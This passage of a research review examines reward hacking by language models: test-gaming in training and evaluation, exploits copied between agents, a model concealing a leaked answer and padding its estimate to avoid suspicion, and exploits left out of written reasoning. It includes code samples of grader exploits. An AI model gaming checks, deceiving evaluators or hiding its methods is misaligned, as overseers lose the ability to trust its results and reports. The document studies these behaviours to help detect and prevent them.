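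Hacker-Opus behaved normally where there was no clear grader or where misconduct wouldn't raise its score. Anthropic found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain rewards beyond the current task. In the harmful cases, its chain of thought showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well.

Hacker-Opus seems to have learned a disposition to seek reward. It attacked outside systems, which a collection of tactics for skipping and changing tests can't easily explain. It also didn't misbehave where there was no grader, as it should have if it had turned towards bad conduct in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, sabotaged research code. Hacker-Opus also seems to have generalised much further than Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which often failed to look for an exploit in unfamiliar tasks.

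Anthropic based some of its simulations on real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. The simulations show that exploitable training environments can produce a model that acts this way, but not that this happened at OpenAI.

The starting checkpoint is also an imperfect comparison because Hacker-Opus had more RL of every kind, which could have made it better at carrying out a long attack.

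Anthropic's researchers found it very hard to recognise Hacker-Opus as misaligned from normal tests of its behaviour. An evaluator who used only tasks without a visible grader could accurately report no cheating and conclude that training had taught the model none, even though another evaluator would find a great deal of it on scored tasks.

### Whether varied training makes cheating more general

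Hacker-Opus may have generalised further partly because it trained in so many environments. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a developer can afford 8,000 training updates and divides them equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can gain only from that environment's updates, while a general strategy can gain from all of them:

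| Exploitable environments | Updates that can strengthen each local trick | Updates that can strengthen a general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 |

When a model trains in only two environments, an environment-specific trick that it already uses fairly often could become dominant before it learns a rare general strategy. Training in 80 environments reinforces each trick much less, so the model is more likely to learn the general strategy.

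In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reasoning about reward is before training, the more varied the training must be for that reasoning to prevail. The variety required rises with rarity in roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. For example, if reasoning that was ten times rarer needed five times as much variety, reasoning that was a hundred times rarer would need about 25 times as much.

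The experiments give the prediction mixed support. Hacker-Opus fits it, but the models in *Countdown-Code* began to special-case programming tests after RL on a single arithmetic game. Yudelson and Ivanov varied their environments to encourage general cheating, but mostly saw models learn a toolkit of specific exploits.

They suggest that variety could reduce wider misbehaviour. A model that learns a few exploits in a narrow setting might see itself as a cheater, while one that meets many different loopholes might learn a separate strategy for each. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and that it is hard to distinguish from insufficient training.

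Comparing these experiments can't show how the variety of training environments affects cheating on unseen exploits, because they used different models, exploits and amounts of training. A direct test would train copies of one model on 2, 8 and 80 exploitable environments, using the same amount of compute for each, then give every copy the same held-out exploits. Testing each copy with and without a request to cheat, as EleutherAI did, would show whether variety made the model more willing to cheat or only better at finding loopholes.

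## How the task at hand changes whether and how a model cheats

The training experiments compared differently trained models on the same test, but researchers can also compare one model's behavior across different tasks. If the model cheats far more on some tasks than on others, something in the tasks must contribute, even if training taught the model to respond to it.

### When the model can see the scoring code

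In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST but over 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where it could read the scoring function. METR says this access may explain the gap, but so might the different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) used for the two sets of tasks, and the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

METR's search methods may also have widened the gap. On HCAST, it used another model to flag suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, it checked unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and so also found many failed attempts to cheat. METR didn't change these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the visible code.

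METR varied the prompt on one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each wording. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

Visible scoring code doesn't make every model cheat, however. One test gave about 80 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 250 hard Python puzzles in which the scoring code was the puzzle itself. Each puzzle was a function `f`, and the model had to write a function `g` whose result made `f` return true. A simplified example shows how a model could cheat:

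```python
def f(s):                       # the puzzle
    return len(s) == 3 and s.count("a") == 4

class Fake(str):                # the cheat
    def __len__(self):
        return 3

def g():
    return Fake("aaaa")
```

No three-letter string contains four a's, but this four-letter string is coded to give its length as 3. Some of the real puzzles were also impossible. One asked for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and a model answered with objects whose arithmetic operations were defined to give false results.

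All the models could read `f`, but most hardly ever cheated. In every model family compared, the reasoning version cheated at least twice as often as the non-reasoning one, and typically about 3.5 times as often. The biggest gap was in Microsoft's Phi-4 family, where the non-reasoning model cheated in 5 of 2,500 attempts and one reasoning version cheated in 114 of 2,500.

The puzzles were the same for every model, so the differences in cheating rates must come from the models or from how they were run. The differences could reflect a readiness to cheat learned in RL, but a model that reasons for longer also has more time to find a loophole. No model that was bad at solving the puzzles honestly cheated often, which suggests that finding these exploits took some skill.

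Thaman changed the environment and kept the models the same. The changes included stricter checks on submissions, protected scoring files and less access to other files. Across 13 models, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one task, o3 had copied its answer from a folder of grading data. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task without cheating.

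This is evidence that o3 discovered the shortcut in context rather than applying a fixed tactic, because it could do the work and took the shortcut only when the folder was there. But a model that had learned to use loopholes would also work honestly if it couldn't find one. The fall to 0.8% also doesn't show that the models stopped looking for loopholes, since they couldn't read a folder that no longer existed.

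### Difficulty, instructions and memory

None of the 13 models cheated less on Thaman's harder versions of the tasks. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Sonnet alone could be due to chance, but the pattern across all the models is very unlikely to be chance.

The same pattern appears in games, which are further from ordinary coding work. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted exploits in it. A model could open a file containing the solution, or read the game's source code and use a bug in it. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. A program recorded each of these acts, so the count didn't depend on another model's judgement.

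The researchers varied the difficulty by reducing the number of guesses in the word game Wordle from six to two and adding disks or shuffles to two other puzzles. Most of the five models tested cheated more as the games got harder. In two-guess Wordle, one model read the source code and found that the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It chose to guess a single letter so that the program would reveal the rest.

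Forbidding exploits reduced cheating in all five models but didn't eliminate it. Pressure had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even cheated less when the prompt threatened them with punishment or replacement, and Roth and colleagues have no explanation for this.

They also hid the Wordle solution at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and deep in a crowded directory. Cheating fell with each increase in difficulty. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 always opened the file when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to find it. At least in this game, then, these two models would use an available answer but did not tend to search for one. However, a prompt that gives a file's location can look like an invitation to open it.

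In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. They often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. No training took place between games, but once a model had found the file, it knew where to look and could cheat again with almost no effort. An evaluator who saw only the later games could easily mistake a discovery from an earlier game for a tactic learned in training.

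The models' rates also depended heavily on the type of exploit:

| Model | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Inserted text into the opponent's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |

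The same models don't rank high in every column, as they would if each had a single general readiness to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs least often of these five but read its opponent's instructions most often. In one game of Wordle, it rejected the short-guess bug because using it would break the rules, then went on looking for where the program stored the secret word. The models seem to differ in which acts they treat as cheating. Some may not have meant to cheat, since the standard prompt didn't forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do so out of curiosity.

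A model can solve a task legitimately in one run and cheat on the same task in another. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *BenchShield*, where the task was to match records that belong to the same entity. In one run, the agent built a working method from the data it had been given. In another, it downloaded the hidden answers from the task's public repository and converted them into the required format. Both runs passed. Across three benchmarks, exploits typically appeared partway through a run, after legitimate work. This is consistent with a model cheating when it gets stuck, whether or not training taught it to.

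### Exploits copied from other agents

A task can also contain a finished exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Meta and Duke University, tested whether agents would copy one from a teammate. The researchers first trained two small models on documents about exploits and then with RL. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B learned mainly to falsify test reports with a `conftest.py` file, while Gemma-3-12B learned mainly to exit the tests early.

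They then gave 14 other models 163 programming problems. Each model saw three, five or ten solutions that one of the two cheating models had written for other problems, with a note that these had passed the automated grader. Nobody asked the models to cheat. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak grader and failed a strict one.

These are the rates for six of the models when they saw ten solutions. In the control, the solutions came from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that had read the documents but hadn't been through RL, and so rarely used the exploits:

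| Model that saw the solutions | From the `conftest.py` cheater | From the early-exit cheater | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The prompt in every condition mentioned that pytest loads extra files before it runs tests. That hint alone almost never led to cheating, so the exploits in the teammate's code must have made the difference. This may also help explain why evaluators haven't reported models using the `conftest.py` patch unprompted. Claude Opus 4.7 was able and often willing to use it, but hardly ever did until it saw an example.

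The differences between models show that the task doesn't fully explain the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 saw the same kind of examples, but one cheated nearly five times as often as the other. GPT-5.5 seemed very unlikely to cheat until the researchers let it revise failed solutions. Then, after seeing ten solutions from the `conftest.py` cheater, it cheated on about 25% of the problems it had failed at first.

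*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* suggests that agents copied `conftest.py` more readily than an exit call because the file looks like a normal part of a test setup, while an exit call has no obvious purpose in a solution. Some agents may therefore have copied the file without intending to cheat. A model could have included it because its team seemed to use it, then made a mistake in its own code. The patched report would have hidden the mistake, and the researchers would have counted the attempt as a cheat.

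Whether Llama 3.3 70B used an exploit depended on how the exploit reached it. It almost never copied one from code. But when Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a plan for it to follow, Llama cheated on 16% of problems, and on 41% when both models could revise their work after a failure. With plans from an honest model, Llama didn't cheat.

The study also let exploits pass along a chain of agents, each seeing solutions that the agent before it had written. Its theory explains why difficulty matters here. Suppose that each agent sees k solutions and that a small share x of them contain an exploit. The chance of seeing an exploit is then about kx. If an agent copies one that it sees with probability θ, about kxθ of its attempts will cheat. If its honest attempts pass at a rate u, cheats will make up about kxθ/u of the next set of passing solutions. Each step therefore multiplies the share of cheats by:

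R = kθ / u

In an example with invented numbers, each agent sees five solutions and copies an exploit 10% of the time. On easy tasks, where 80% of honest attempts pass, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.6, and the exploit dies out. On hard tasks, where 30% pass, R is about 1.7 and the exploit spreads. It spreads because fewer honest attempts pass, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

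On hard tasks, the early exit did spread from one copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro to the next, and the comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive. Qwen3-235B cheated 87% of the time when shown ten solutions from the sixth agent in the chain, compared with 16% when shown the original cheater's code. None of these agents had been trained on the exploit during the study, so an exploit can become more common and more refined without further RL.

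### Exploits that look new

An exploit that nobody has reported before may seem more likely to be a fresh discovery. Anthropic reports two such cases in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model had to speed up the training of a language model. It found a function that ran before the grader started the clock and moved the main computation there. In outline:

```python
def prepare(data):              # runs before the clock starts
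    global answer
    answer = slow_calculation(data)

def timed_call(data):           # the only part the grader times
    return answer
```

In the other, it had to build a forecasting model. It found the grader's test data and trained the forecasting model on them.

Anthropic says only that it had not observed these exploits before "in these evaluations". It had given the same tasks to earlier models, so the change probably came from the new model, Mythos Preview, rather than the tasks. Mythos Preview may have been better at finding loopholes, or its training may have rewarded similar tricks. Its higher scores on these tasks show that it was more capable, but don't rule out the training explanation.

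An exploit that is new to the evaluator may still have appeared in training. Yudelson and Ivanov's models, for example, learned during RL to work out answers before a timer started. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's training transcripts could also have missed a rare exploit. If an exploit occurs in one attempt in a million, a random sample of 300,000 attempts has about a 74% chance of containing no examples. RL could still reward that exploit many times over a long run.

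Whether an exploit counts as new also depends on how broadly the evaluator defines it. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks each proof. The agent turned on a setting that skips the check, then submitted something that wasn't a proof. The setting is specific to Lean, but disabling a checker is a familiar exploit. A model could have learned to disable checkers in training and found the Lean setting on its own.

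### Searches for answers that don't exist

Unlike in the cases so far, where models used something that existed, models in METR's Rust task tried to read solutions that didn't exist. METR suspected this was a habit they had learned in training.

It is also plausible that the model mistakenly expected the problems to come with solutions. Collections of programming-contest problems often include them, and METR's task gave the model a set of such problems. A programmer who knew similar collections might well write code that expects a field named `solutions`, run it and find nothing. Training could have taught the model what these collections usually contain without rewarding it for cheating.

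The model's next step would help separate the two explanations. If it was mistaken about the data, it should drop the idea once it saw that the field was missing. Searching other directories or trying to download the answers would show a stronger commitment to finding them. METR's account doesn't describe how often the models gave up or kept looking, so this evidence for a learned habit is weak.

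An evaluator could test this more directly with three versions of the task, none of which contains any solutions. The evaluator would tell the model that solutions are included in the first version, not mention them in the second, and state clearly that there are none in the third. A model that searches only because it wrongly guesses that solutions are included should stop in the third version. If it kept searching, the search would look much more like a learned habit, especially if an earlier checkpoint stopped.

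Even then, the evaluator would have to rule out ordinary exploration. In Roth and colleagues' games, models sometimes looked through the files for hints before they had any sign that a solution existed. But the prompt allowed them to use the file system, so looking around was a natural first step.

### What a chain of thought can show

Models often describe what they are doing in their written reasoning. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. In a trial with OpenAI, METR found that passages a classifier had flagged in o3's private reasoning closely matched what the model wrote in its output.

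But a model can also leave the exploit out of its written reasoning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calls it "implicit" reward hacking when a model writes plausible reasoning that conceals the shortcut it took. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering how a grader would score it, though its written reasoning didn't mention this.

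The study of copied exploits is a useful check because its researchers knew where the two source models got their exploits. When Qwen2.5-Coder-14B cheated, its reasoning mentioned the exploit about 70% of the time. Gemma-3-12B's reasoning never did, although training gave both models the same information and rewarded both for cheating. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, which may explain some of the omissions. Still, an investigator who read only Gemma's reasoning could not have learned where its exploit came from.

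A plan that a model writes out doesn't show where the plan came from either. RL changes a model's weights but doesn't give it a record of the attempts that earned rewards, so a model has no obvious way to report that it learned an exploit in training. When it writes "I notice a bug in the code", this may be true, but RL may also have taught it to look for bugs there. RL reinforces the reasoning in a successful attempt along with the exploit, so a model can learn to work out the same trick each time.

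The order of events is better evidence of where an exploit came from than the model's explanation. If a model describes an exploit before opening any file that hints at it, the idea probably came from training or pretraining. If the idea appears only after the model has read the grader, it is more likely that the model discovered the exploit during the task. In the task with the folder of grading data, o3 listed the files, noticed the folder and only then copied the answer.

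Sometimes a model finds an answer by accident. An early version of Mythos Preview had been told not to read certain database records. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic found no internal activity associated with cheating while the model wrote the search, but found strong activity of this kind once the answer appeared. The model therefore came across the answer by accident, but its readiness to use the answer and hide the source could have come from training.

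Researchers could test a clue's influence by removing it and rerunning the model many times from the point just before it read the clue. If the model still proposed the exploit about as often, the clue can't have been the exploit's main source. If the exploit disappeared, the model needed the clue, although training might still have taught it how to use one.
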